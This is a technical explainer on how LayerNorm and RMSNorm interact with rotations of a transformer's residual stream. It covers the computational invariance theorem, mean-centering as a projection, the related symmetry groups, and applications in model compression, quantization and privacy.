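# LayerNorm, RMSNorm and rotation: whether normalization layers give a transformer a privileged basis

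## Background: the residual stream, normalization layers and what a privileged basis is

A normalization layer rescales a list of numbers to a standard size before a neural network's next computation uses it. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, normalize before almost every step, usually with LayerNorm (layer normalization) or its simpler successor RMSNorm (root mean square normalization). Engineers adopted both to make training faster and steadier, but they also matter to researchers who study what a trained network computes. A transformer keeps its intermediate results in long vectors, and these researchers want to know whether the individual numbers in such a vector mean anything, or whether they depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, like the orientation of the grid on a map. Every other operation that reads or writes these vectors works equally well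 with any axes, but normalization may not.

### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix then gives each token a vector of d numbers. The width d is 1,600 in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3-8B. The vectors then pass through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each token separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary.

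Transformer components read from the residual stream and write to it only through matrices. A reading matrix takes the stream as input, and a writing matrix produces output that is added to the stream. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with three reading matrices, which produce its queries, keys and values, and one writing matrix. A basic MLP layer has one reading matrix and one writing matrix, with a nonlinear function between them. The embedding matrix writes to the stream, and the unembedding matrix reads from it.

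Most transformers normalize just before they read. With x for the stream at one token, a block computes

x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x″ = x′ + MLP(Norm(x′))

where the attention term also draws on the normalized vectors of other tokens. This arrangement is called pre-norm. Each layer normalizes its own copy, the stream itself stays as it was, and one last normalization comes before the unembedding. Since nothing rescales the stream, it tends to grow. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models and found that the length of the stream vectors rises from layer to layer, with a large spread between tokens. Normalization cut that spread by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the model.

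The first transformers instead added each layer's output to the stream and then normalized the sum, so the stream itself passed through every normalization (post-norm). *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang et al., 2020) showed that this design produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, so the learning rate has to start very small and rise slowly. Without this warm-up, the paper's post-norm German–English translation model scored 8.45 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with around 34 with it. Pre-norm models trained well without any warm-up. More recently, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) tuned both designs at sizes from 4 million to 134 million parameters and found that pre-norm scales better over that range.

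Some current models are exceptions. According to Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes a layer's output just before adding it to the stream, and Google's Gemma 3 normalizes both a layer's input and its output. The discussion below assumes the plain pre-norm block.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

LayerNorm is the older of the two. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, wanted a substitute for batch normalization, which standardizes each neuron's input using its average and spread over a batch of training examples. That had sped up training considerably, but it depends on the size of the batch and fits badly with recurrent networks, which process sequences of varying length. Their alternative takes the average and spread over the neurons of one layer for a single example. Applied to a vector x with d coordinates, it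 computes

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + bᵢ

Here μ is the mean of the d coordinates and σ² is their variance. Subtracting μ is called mean-centering, and the division then scales the centered vector to a standard length, √d. Finally, the layer multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain gᵢ and adds a learned bias bᵢ. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) notes that the constant ε only prevents division by zero. It is typically tiny, such as one millionth, and most theoretical arguments drop it.

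Ba, Kiros and Hinton originally applied layer normalization to the summed inputs of neurons, after the weight matrix and before the nonlinearity. They gave each neuron its own gain and bias, which was natural because each coordinate belonged to a neuron. A pre-norm transformer applies the same formula to the residual stream, where it is much less clear that a coordinate corresponds to a distinct unit.

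RMSNorm drops the centering. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that LayerNorm owes its success to the rescaling and that subtracting the mean contributes little. So they divided by the root mean square of the coordinates and left the mean alone:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

Implementations add a small ε under this root too. When the coordinates have zero mean, the division gives the same result as in LayerNorm. Besides omitting the mean subtraction, RMSNorm has no learned bias, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025).

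For example, the vector x = (3, 1, −1, 5) has a root mean square of 3. With gains of 1 and no bias, RMSNorm divides x by 3 and returns (1, 0.33, −0.33, 1.67), which points in the same direction as x. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, 2, to get (1, −1, −3, 3), then divides by the standard deviation, about 2.24. The result, (0.45, −0.45, −1.34, 1.34), points in a different direction from x.

Zhang and Sennrich found comparable quality at lower cost, with running time 7% to 64% shorter depending on the model. In one recurrent translation model, RMSNorm scored 22.4 BLEU against LayerNorm's 22.6 on one test set and 23.7 against 23.6 on another, while a thousand training steps took 501 seconds instead of 665. (Guo and colleagues caution that dropping the subtraction may also give up some benefits of centering for training.)

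Language models have largely moved from LayerNorm to RMSNorm. Of the seven that Gupta and colleagues studied, GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and two Pythia models use LayerNorm, while the newer Llama 2 and Llama 3 use RMSNorm. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) also lists T5, Qwen and DeepSeek as using RMSNorm, and gives LayerNorm as the default in the vision transformer, which applies the same architecture to images. Vision models may be making the same change. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer, replaces every LayerNorm with RMSNorm, for a gain of 0.2 percentage points on ImageNet classification with a medium-sized model.

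### Bases, rotations and privilege

Writing a vector as d numbers requires a basis, which is a set of d axes. Each number is a coordinate, the vector's extent along one axis. The first coordinate's axis is the direction (1, 0, …, 0), and so on. A computer has to store the residual stream in some basis, and the question is whether that basis is special.

A rotation is a linear map that preserves all lengths and angles. Its matrix R is orthogonal, meaning that RᵀR is the identity, so the transpose Rᵀ undoes the rotation. (Reflections satisfy the same equation and count as rotations here.) An operation f commutes with rotation if f(Rx) = R f(x) for every R and every x, so that rotating before or after applying f gives the same result. Tripling a vector commutes with rotation. ReLU, which many MLP layers use, does not, because it sets every negative coordinate to zero and which coordinates are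 negative depends on where the axes are. For example, rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the same rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71).

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues say that a representation has a privileged basis when some aspect of the architecture encourages features to align with the axes. By "features" they mean the properties of the input that a network represents. They count the activations inside an MLP layer as privileged, because of the nonlinear function there, and the residual stream, queries, keys and values as not privileged. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single MLP neuron responds to, though the question is often hard to answer, but not to ask the same about coordinate 712 of the residual stream if other axes would have worked just as well.

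Later writers have used the phrase more loosely, and at least three different claims now go under it.

In one sense, a basis is privileged if some operation in the network's architecture treats the coordinate directions differently from other directions, as ReLU does. We can determine this algebraically, without examining a trained model.

Another claim is that a trained model's activations have different statistics along the stored axes than along randomly chosen directions. The best-known example is outlier dimensions, a few coordinates whose values far exceed all the others. Only measurement can establish this claim, which neither follows from the architectural claim nor implies it. A network could contain an operation that depends on the axes and still spread its activity evenly over them. Training can also make the axes statistically unusual even if no operation in the finished network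 depends on them. For example, Adam, the standard optimizer, rescales the update of each weight separately, so its updates depend on the basis in which the weights are stored.

The remaining claim is that certain directions matter because the weights use them. Each token in the vocabulary has a row u in the unembedding matrix, and its logit is the dot product u·x (leaving the last normalization aside). Moving the stream along u raises that logit, so u is an important direction. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues also found that in wide models the embedding and unembedding matrices mostly use a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions, which makes a whole subspace special. None of this privileges a coordinate. Rotating both the stream and the unembedding by R makes the logit (Ru)·(Rx), which still equals u·x, and the important direction becomes Ru, which can be at any angle to the axes.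 Finding that a model depends on particular directions is therefore no evidence of a privileged basis in either of the other two senses, though people sometimes present it that way.

### Why the residual stream seemed to have no privileged basis

The original argument, from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, is short. Leave normalization out for the moment. Every layer then reads the stream through a matrix and writes to it through a matrix. Pick any rotation R and replace every writing matrix W by RW, rotating any bias that a layer adds to the stream in the same way. Everything that enters the stream now arrives rotated, so the stream, being a sum, is Rx where it used to be x. Replace every reading matrix V by VRᵀ. What a layer receives is

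VRᵀ(Rx) = Vx

exactly as before. Every query, key, value, neuron and logit keeps its old value, while the d numbers in the stream have all changed. The behavior of the network cannot depend on which of these versions someone happens to have stored.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, generalize the argument from R to any invertible linear map, with its inverse applied on the reading side. For example, doubling the first coordinate in every writing matrix and halving it in every reading matrix changes nothing downstream. They also predict that if the model's choice of basis is arbitrary, a large feature should spread over many coordinates, contributing roughly 1/√d of its size to each, or about 1/64 in a model of width d = 4,096. This prediction needs the extra assumption that training doesn't favor any basis, because the algebra establishes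 only that all these networks compute the same function, not which of them an optimizer will find.

A real transformer, however, reads a normalized copy of x, and normalization is not linear. Doubling x would double the output of a linear map, but it leaves LayerNorm(x) unchanged, apart from the effect of ε. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues knew this and set it aside, reasoning that LayerNorm is a fixed linear map plus a constant except for the division, and that the division only multiplies the vector by a number. But this number depends on the vector, so it differs from token to token and from layer to layer. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah call LayerNorm the one notable operation in a standard transformer's forward pass (the computation from input to output) that depends on the basis.

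The version with arbitrary invertible maps fails at once. Doubling the first coordinate of the stream changes its root mean square, and with it the normalized value of every other coordinate, which no fixed change to the reading matrices can repair. For rotations the outcome is less obvious. With RMSNorm in place, and ⊙ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate, a layer in the rotated network receives

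VRᵀ( g ⊙ Rx / RMS(Rx) )

and Rᵀ no longer stands next to the R that it has to cancel. The division and the gain lie between them, and in LayerNorm the subtraction of the mean does too. The argument goes through only if R can pass through each of these steps unchanged.

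## Why dividing by the norm commutes with rotation, and what follows for the whole model

RMSNorm divides a vector by a number that depends only on the vector's length, and rotations preserve length. RMSNorm therefore commutes with every rotation if it has no gain, or if it has a scalar gain, which multiplies all coordinates by the same number. One can then rotate the residual stream of an entire transformer without changing any of its outputs.

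### The proof and an example

Write ‖x‖ for the length of x, so that ‖x‖² = xᵀx = x₁² + … + x_d². For any orthogonal matrix R,

‖Rx‖² = (Rx)ᵀ(Rx) = xᵀRᵀRx = xᵀx = ‖x‖²

RMSNorm with a scalar gain γ computes

N(x) = γx / √(‖x‖²/d + ε)

Replacing x by Rx turns the numerator into γRx and leaves the denominator alone, so

N(Rx) = γRx / √(‖x‖²/d + ε) = R N(x)

*Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof with the scalar gain, and *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) states the same result without a gain. In both versions the identity is exact for any constant ε, because ε is added to a quantity that the rotation doesn't change.

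The vector x = (3, 4) has a root mean square of √12.5, or about 3.54. Rotating x by 45 degrees gives (−0.71, 4.95), and dividing that by 3.54 gives (−0.2, 1.4). Dividing first gives (0.85, 1.13), and rotating that also gives (−0.2, 1.4).

Stretches and shears do not commute with normalization. Doubling the first coordinate of x gives (6, 4), which has a root mean square of 5.10, so normalization returns (1.18, 0.78). Normalizing first and doubling afterwards gives (1.70, 1.13). A shear that adds the second coordinate to the first gives (1.23, 0.70) when applied before normalization and (1.98, 1.13) when applied after.

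In both cases the two results point in the same direction and differ only in length. The same is true of any invertible matrix A. Leaving ε aside,

N(Ax) = (‖x‖ / ‖Ax‖) · A N(x)

For a rotation, the factor in brackets is 1. If it were some other constant, the next weight matrix could absorb it. But for the doubling, the factor changes with the input, so no fixed matrix can correct for it. It is 0.5 when x lies along the first axis, 1 when x lies along the second, and 0.69 for (3, 4).

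### A numerical check

Bouquet, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026) tested the identity on six kinds of normalization layer in *KroQuant*. They work on quantization, which stores a network's numbers in very few bits (four, in their case) and often loses less accuracy after a suitable change of basis. The change of basis adds no computation at run time if neighboring weights can absorb it, but a normalization layer that doesn't commute with it can prevent this.

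Bouquet and colleagues tested each layer on 32 random vectors of width 64, using one random 64-by-64 rotation. They rotated the vectors, normalized them and rotated them back, then compared the result with normalizing the original vectors directly. They reported the largest difference in any coordinate.

| Layer | What depends on the axes | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | nothing | 0.0000017 |
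| LayerNorm | the mean over coordinates | 0.92 |
| BatchNorm | a separate mean and divisor for each coordinate | 1.3 |
| GroupNorm | a separate mean and divisor for each group of coordinates | 2.1 |
| AdaLN | the mean over coordinates, plus a scale and shift for each | 4.2 |
| AdaRMSNorm | a scale for each coordinate | 4.4 |

AdaLN and AdaRMSNorm are adaptive versions of LayerNorm and RMSNorm. Image generators use AdaLN to adjust each coordinate's scale and shift to the current generation step.

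The difference for RMSNorm is rounding error. The other differences are as large as the values themselves, since normalized coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The AdaRMSNorm result also shows that a separate scale for each coordinate is enough to stop normalization from commuting with rotation, even without mean subtraction.

These numbers are maxima over 2,048 entries from a single random draw, so they are weak evidence of how much the axes matter in a trained model. LayerNorm's mean-centering, for example, removes only one of 64 directions.

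### Following one vector through a rotated transformer

A whole model can be rotated by choosing one orthogonal matrix R and replacing each writing matrix W with RW and each reading matrix V with VRᵀ, as in the argument without normalization. The writing matrices are the embedding and the output matrices of the attention and MLP layers. Any learned position vectors and the biases of those output matrices are also multiplied by R. The reading matrices are the query, key and value matrices, the MLP's input matrix and the unembedding. Their biases, such as those of the MLP's neurons, stay the same.

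Assume for now that every normalization layer is an RMSNorm with no gain or a scalar gain. Let x be the embedding of a token in the original model.

1. The rotated model starts with Rx.
2. The attention layer normalizes its copy of the stream and obtains N(Rx) = R N(x).
3. The query matrix, now W_Q Rᵀ, computes W_Q RᵀR N(x) = W_Q N(x), which is the original query. The keys and values also come out as before, at this token and at every other. So the attention scores are the same, and each head collects the same mixture of values.
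4. The output matrix writes Ra, where a is the vector that the attention layer wrote in the original model.
5. The addition gives Rx + Ra = R(x + a).
6. The MLP normalizes this sum and gets R N(x + a). Its input matrix cancels the rotation, so every neuron receives its original input and has its original activation. The output matrix then writes Rm in place of the original m.
7. The stream is now R(x + a + m), and the next block starts in the same situation as the first.
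8. After the last block, the final normalization yields R N(y), where y is the original final vector. The unembedding, now URᵀ, returns URᵀR N(y) = U N(y), the original logits.

The nonlinear function in the MLP does not commute with rotation, but it doesn't need to because, as Thrash and colleagues point out, the rotation cancels before the nonlinearity and returns only at the output. The same goes for the softmax in attention, which turns scores into weights, and for rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by turning its query and key vectors. All three operate on numbers that are identical in the two models.

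Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, list all the replacements for a pre-norm transformer. A model with L blocks has 6L + 3 matrices to change: six in each block, plus the token embedding, the position embedding and the unembedding. Some models use one matrix, with a row for each token, for both embedding and unembedding. They can still do so after the change, because both uses require multiplying every row by the same rotation.

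Gong and colleagues also ran the procedure on a small, randomly initialized transformer with about a million parameters and measured the largest change in its predicted next-token distribution. With RMSNorm and one shared rotation, there was essentially no change. Giving each matrix an independent random rotation changed the predictions considerably. Replacing RMSNorm with LayerNorm while keeping the shared rotation changed them only very slightly, but an untrained network hasn't learned to use the axes, so that result is weak evidence about trained networks.

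Other vectors inside the network can't be rotated as freely as the residual stream. Yukhimchuk and colleagues also change the basis inside each attention head and each MLP. They can rotate a head's queries and keys together, because attention scores are dot products, which a shared rotation preserves. If the model uses rotary position embeddings, the rotation must also commute with those, so they restrict themselves to rotating pairs of coordinates separately. Inside the MLP they only reorder the neurons, because the nonlinearity acts on each one individually. So the MLP's basis is privileged in the architectural sense, while this idealized model's residual stream can be rotated in any way.

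### The computational invariance theorem

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) stated the result as a theorem in *SliceGPT* and named the property computational invariance. They needed it for a compression method that rotates a model before deleting parts of it.

The theorem treats attention and MLP layers alike. Each takes a normalized vector n and computes

W_out σ(W_in n + b_in) + b_out

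where σ stands for everything nonlinear in the layer. (For attention, σ also mixes information between tokens.) If the normalization layers only divide by the length, then for any orthogonal d-by-d matrix R the following replacements leave the network's function unchanged:

- E becomes RE for the embedding
- W_in becomes W_in Rᵀ in every layer
- W_out becomes RW_out and b_out becomes Rb_out in every layer
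- U becomes URᵀ for the unembedding

The input biases and any bias on the logits stay the same. Ashkboos and colleagues write vectors as rows, so their matrices appear on the opposite sides, with Q in place of Rᵀ.

Hardly any language model, as released, meets the condition on the normalization layers, so Ashkboos and colleagues move the mean subtraction and the per-coordinate gains into neighboring weights before applying the theorem. Whether this is always possible is a separate question from the invariance.

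The placement of the normalization layers doesn't matter much. The forward pass in the SliceGPT proof normalizes the stream itself after every addition, as in a post-norm model. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) restates the theorem for pre-norm models, and the argument is the same. It requires only that the normalization commutes with R and that the sum of two rotated vectors is the rotated sum. The proof also covers an RMSNorm on a layer's output, whether it replaces the one on the input, as in OLMo 2, or is used alongside it, as in Gemma 3, provided that it has no per-coordinate gain.

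The QuaRot paper adds that the output stays the same "assuming sufficient precision". Computers round each coordinate separately, and rounding does not commute with rotation. The effect is small at the precision models normally run at, but at four bits per number it is large enough that the choice of basis affects accuracy, which is why people who compress models care about rotations.

### Why all layers share one rotation

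The theorem requires a single R for the whole network because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If the stream arrives as Rx but a layer writes its output in a different basis, as R′a, the sum Rx + R′a is generally not a rotated version of x + a, and the next layer cannot recover the original sum.

Ashkboos and colleagues ran into this problem with SliceGPT. The method rotates the stream so that its axes line up with the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the activity lies along them. It then deletes the coordinates that carry the least activity. They had planned to use one rotation for the whole model, but they found that the activations at different blocks were not aligned, so each block needed its own rotation.

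Their solution puts an extra matrix on the skip connection, the path that carries the stream around a layer to the point where the layer adds its output. If the stream arrives in basis R₁ and the layer writes in basis R₂, the extra matrix is R₂R₁ᵀ, and the sum becomes

R₂R₁ᵀ(R₁x) + R₂a = R₂x + R₂a = R₂(x + a)

Everything after this point is in the new basis. The next normalization causes no difficulty, since R₂ is itself a rotation.

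Unlike the other changes, this one adds computation. The skip connection has no weight matrix that could absorb R₂R₁ᵀ, so the model has to do an extra d-by-d multiplication for every token. Deleting coordinates makes the extra matrix smaller, and Thrash and colleagues note that the computation it requires falls with the square of the remaining width.

A network without skip connections would not have this restriction. Each layer could write its output in its own basis and the next layer could undo the rotation, giving one free rotation per layer. Gong and colleagues describe this case as a chain of rotations, and observe that it also holds approximately if each layer's output is much larger than the residual stream it is added to. In an ordinary transformer, the skip connections make all layers share one basis, though nothing determines which one.

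### From invertible maps to rotations

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah observed that without normalization, any invertible linear map could replace R. Normalization rules out most of these maps.

Suppose that the stream is Ax instead of x, for some invertible A. For the model to work as before, there has to be a fixed matrix B that recovers the normalized vector, so that B N(Ax) = N(x) for every x. Leaving ε aside and canceling the common factors, this means

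BAx = (‖Ax‖ / ‖x‖) · x

So BA sends every vector to a multiple of itself. Only multiples of the identity do this, so ‖Ax‖ / ‖x‖ is the same constant c for all nonzero x. The matrix R = A/c therefore preserves all lengths, which means it is orthogonal. Hence A = cR and B = Rᵀ.

Only rotations and an overall scaling by the constant c survive, though the usual statement mentions only rotations. In a pre-norm model, one can multiply everything written to the stream by 10 without changing the reading matrices, because the division removes the factor. With ε in place, this is exact only if ε is also multiplied by 100.

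Bouquet and colleagues also note that a linear layer can compensate for any invertible change to its input, while RMSNorm commutes only with orthogonal changes. Elsewhere, their paper lists a method based on general invertible matrices among those that language models can absorb through RMSNorm, but their own criterion rules this out.

The argument requires B to work for every possible x. A particular trained model might have symmetries beyond the rotations. For example, if its stream vectors never left some subspace, A could act arbitrarily outside that subspace. Such extra symmetries depend on the weights, whereas every model of this type has the rotations.

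Counting parameters shows the size of the reduction. A general d-by-d matrix has d² free entries. For an orthogonal matrix, the equation RᵀR = I requires d columns of length 1 and d(d − 1)/2 pairs of columns at right angles. These d(d + 1)/2 conditions leave

d² − d(d + 1)/2 = d(d − 1)/2

free parameters. That is one in the plane, where a single angle describes a rotation, and three in ordinary space. At the width of Llama-3-8B, d = 4,096, it is 8,386,560, compared with 16,777,216 for arbitrary matrices.

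Normalization removes slightly more than half of the freedom to change basis. Any invertible matrix is a stretch along some set of perpendicular directions followed by a rotation. Dividing by the norm rules out any stretch except a uniform one, but permits the rotation. The remaining 8.4 million parameters are about a thousandth of the model's total, but they are enough to change every coordinate of every stream vector.

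### What lengths and angles mean in the stream

Without the stretches, the angles between stream vectors and their relative lengths no longer depend on how the weights are stored, which helps anyone who studies these vectors. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, but multiplying the second coordinate by 10 gives (1, 0) and (1, 10), which are 84 degrees apart. In a transformer without normalization, these could be the same two stream vectors in two versions of the same network. Stretches can also change which of two stream vectors is longer.

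With the division in place, all equivalent versions of the network have the same angles between stream vectors and the same ratios of their lengths. If ε is fixed, the lengths are the same too. Researchers often compare stream vectors by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them and so is the same in every version. They also look for principal components, which depend on both lengths and angles and are the same up to the rotation. But a rotation can change the value of a single coordinate, such as coordinate 712, to anything between minus and plus the vector's length.

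This makes lengths and angles well defined, but not necessarily informative. Two vectors may be close in angle and still have very different effects, because a reading matrix can amplify a small difference and discard a large one. When Thrash and colleagues pruned the residual stream, they found that perturbations in directions their method rated as sensitive generally changed the model's output more than perturbations of the same size in other directions.

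Yukhimchuk and colleagues use the invariance to protect private text. In their setting, a user converts text into embedding vectors and sends them to a company's server, which runs the transformer blocks and returns the result. Because the embedding table is public, the server's operator can recover the text by finding the table entry closest in angle to each vector. To prevent this, the user rotates the vectors by a secret R and gives the server weights rotated to match. The server then performs the same computation without holding an unrotated stream vector.

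The method requires a scalar gain, so Yukhimchuk and colleagues changed the normalization layers of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B and fine-tuned both models on medical abstracts. Without rotation, an attacker could guess the right token within ten tries more than 35% of the time. With rotation, the attacks the researchers tried recovered at most 1.3% of tokens. The models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 0.4%.

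Rotation preserves the lengths of the vectors, the distances between them, the places where a token repeats, and the attention scores, so the server can still see all of these. The paper warns that an attacker who knows some of the text, or who sees the same secret rotation used repeatedly, might do better than the tested attacks.

### Equal outputs, unequal training

Since rotated versions of a network produce the same outputs, they also have the same loss on any data. This doesn't mean that training treats them the same way. Plain gradient descent does: if the initial weights rotate, so do the gradients, and every later step is a rotated copy of the original step. Adam, whose updates depend on the stored basis, doesn't. (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah built a test with rotated models on this difference.)

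Gong and colleagues tried to exploit the symmetry with an optimizer that picks a rotation before each update and applies the update in the rotated coordinates. The theory suggests using one shared rotation for all matrices that read from or write to the residual stream. They compared this with using a separate rotation for each matrix and with using a chain of rotations, one per layer. The chain would be an exact symmetry only in a model without skip connections.

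In preliminary runs, the one shared rotation ended with a higher validation loss than separate rotations on NanoGPT, a model with about 130 million parameters (3.158 compared with 3.150), and a lower loss on NanoChat (3.126 compared with 3.132). The chain had the lowest loss on both models (3.148 and 3.116), even though it departs from the exact symmetry. The differences are small, but these runs provide no evidence that an optimizer has to respect the exact symmetry to train well.

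## Mean-centering and the all-ones direction

LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes each vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), so LayerNorm commutes only with rotations that keep this direction fixed. This restriction leaves nearly all the freedom to rotate, and in most transformers a change to the weights makes the subtraction unnecessary.

### Subtracting the mean is a projection

Let e = (1, 1, …, 1)/√d be the all-ones direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product e·x is the sum of the coordinates divided by √d, which equals √d·μ. The component of x along e is therefore

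(e·x)e = μ(1, 1, …, 1)

Mean-centering subtracts exactly this vector. What remains is Px, where P = I − eeᵀ projects onto the hyperplane perpendicular to e, the set of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero. The standard deviation of the coordinates is ‖Px‖/√d, so LayerNorm without gain or bias computes

L(x) = √d · Px / ‖Px‖ = N(Px)

where N is RMSNorm without a gain. Every output has length √d and lies in the hyperplane, as Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, pointed out. In three dimensions the outputs form a circle, where a plane through the origin cuts a sphere.

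Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, keeps the constant ε and writes

L(x) = √d · Px / √(‖Px‖² + dε)

This puts the outputs slightly inside the sphere. The difference is noticeable only for vectors with nearly equal coordinates, whose outputs are close to zero.

LayerNorm discards two numbers for each vector, its mean and the length of its centered part. If v is a unit vector in the hyperplane, every combination αv + βe with positive α gives the same output, √d·v, and every combination with negative α gives −√d·v. So LayerNorm sends the whole plane spanned by v and e, except the line along e, to two points. The learned gain and bias cannot restore the discarded numbers, because they stay fixed while LayerNorm's mean and divisor change from token to token. Gupta and colleagues contrast this with batch normalization, which uses the same mean and divisor for every vector,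 so a suitable gain and bias can undo it.

### Which rotations still commute

RMSNorm gave the same result for (3, 4) whether the 45-degree rotation came before or after it, but LayerNorm gives different results. If LayerNorm comes first, it subtracts the mean, 3.5, and divides (−0.5, 0.5) by the standard deviation, 0.5, to get (−1, 1), which the rotation turns into (−1.41, 0). If the rotation comes first, it gives (−0.71, 4.95), which LayerNorm turns into (−1, 1). The two results have the same length but point 45 degrees apart.

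To find the rotations that do commute with L, suppose that L(Rx) = R L(x) for every x, and take x = e. Centering maps e to 0, and ε keeps the division defined, so L(e) = 0. Then L(Re) = R L(e) = 0, which requires all coordinates of Re to be equal. Since R preserves length, Re is either e or −e.

Every rotation of this kind works. If Re = ±e, then R(eeᵀ)Rᵀ = eeᵀ, so R commutes with the projection P, and

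L(Rx) = N(PRx) = N(RPx) = R N(Px) = R L(x)

In the plane this leaves only four maps: the identity, the half-turn, the swap of the two coordinates, and the swap with both signs reversed. In three dimensions there are infinitely many, including every rotation about the axis through (1, 1, 1). A half-turn about that axis sends (3, 0, 0) to (−1, 2, 2). LayerNorm maps these two vectors to (1.41, −0.71, −0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71, 0.71), and the same half-turn sends the first output to the second. So LayerNorm treats a vector along one coordinate axis and a vector spread over all three the same way, up to this rotation.

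van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, arrives at these rotations from the shape of the outputs. They lie on a sphere inside a space of d − 1 dimensions, and the rotations of that space form the group called SO(d − 1). Within the full space, these are the rotations that leave e fixed. (Including reflections and maps that reverse e enlarges the group but adds no free parameters.) The title borrows a term from physics, where a gauge symmetry is a redundancy in the description of a system. Here the redundancy is that many sets of weights describe one function.

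The group of rotations that fix the all-ones direction has (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 free parameters, compared with d(d − 1)/2 for all rotations. In GPT-J, a LayerNorm model of width 4,096, mean-centering reduces the count from 8,386,560 to 8,382,465, or by about 0.05%.

Van Nierop also counts the freedom to change basis inside attention heads, and finds 1,473,409 redundant parameters in the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 (1.3%). By his formula, rotations of the residual stream account for 293,761 of these. His equations omit the learned gain and bias, so the count applies to the released model only after the gains are folded into neighboring weights.

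Equivalent sets of weights also matter when training a network that takes another network's weights as input. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) presents one that predicts a transformer's accuracy from its weights. Around the LayerNorm between attention and MLP, its symmetry group allows only reorderings of the coordinates. All reorderings fix e and so commute with L, but there are only finitely many, whereas the rotations that fix e form a continuous family. Tran and colleagues note that layer normalization also brings scaling and sign-flipping symmetries. The simplest follow from the formula, which gives L(cx) = L(x) for any positive c and L(−x) = −L(x). They leave the full symmetry group of a transformer block to future work.

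Mean-centering also permits a change that RMSNorm rules out. Adding the same number to every coordinate of x has no effect on L(x), even if that number depends on x. For any fixed vector w, the map

x → x + (w·x)e

is therefore invisible to every layer that reads the stream through LayerNorm. This map is a shear, and in general it changes both lengths and angles. Choosing w gives d free parameters, one more than the d − 1 that the restriction on rotations takes away. So LayerNorm has a different set of symmetries from RMSNorm, but not a smaller one.

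### Why one special direction is not a privileged basis

Unlike ReLU, mean-centering does not privilege a basis in the architectural sense. It singles out only the all-ones direction, which makes the same angle with every coordinate axis (about 89.1 degrees at width 4,096) and so doesn't distinguish one coordinate from another.

Mean-centering also does not determine where the axes are. A rotation that fixes e can carry the first axis to any unit vector whose coordinates sum to 1. In three dimensions, the half-turn about e sends (1, 0, 0) to (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), and LayerNorm without a gain does not distinguish between the two. Coordinate 712 of the stream is therefore as arbitrary in such a model as it is under RMSNorm. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah were right that LayerNorm depends on the basis, but mean-centering singles out only one direction, e.

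Even this direction is a matter of convention. For an arbitrary rotation R,

RᵀL(Rx) = N(x − (e′·x)e′), with e′ = Rᵀe

Rotating the weights of a LayerNorm model without any other adjustment therefore has the same effect as keeping the original weights and removing the stream's component along e′ instead of e. A randomly oriented vector has about 1/d of its squared length along either direction, which is very little in a wide model. This is probably why Gong and colleagues found that a shared rotation barely changed their untrained LayerNorm transformer's predictions.

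Brody and colleagues ask why a model should delete the all-ones direction, e, rather than a direction learned for each layer. If all layers delete the same direction, the choice doesn't affect which functions the model can compute, because the weights can rotate any direction onto e. The choice could matter if each layer deleted its own direction, because information missing from one layer's input would still reach another's.

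### Converting LayerNorm to RMSNorm

Because L(x) = N(Px), a model whose stream already has zero mean can use RMSNorm in place of LayerNorm. The stream is a sum, so its mean is zero whenever everything written to it has zero mean. One can arrange this by replacing

- E with PE for the token embedding, and likewise for any learned position vectors
- W_out with PW_out in every attention and MLP layer
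- b_out with Pb_out for the biases of those output matrices

In practice, this means subtracting the mean of each embedding vector from its entries, and doing the same for every column of every matrix that writes to the residual stream. For example, a column of the MLP's output matrix is the vector that one neuron adds to the stream when it is active. Once the entries of each column sum to zero, so do the entries of any linear combination of the columns.

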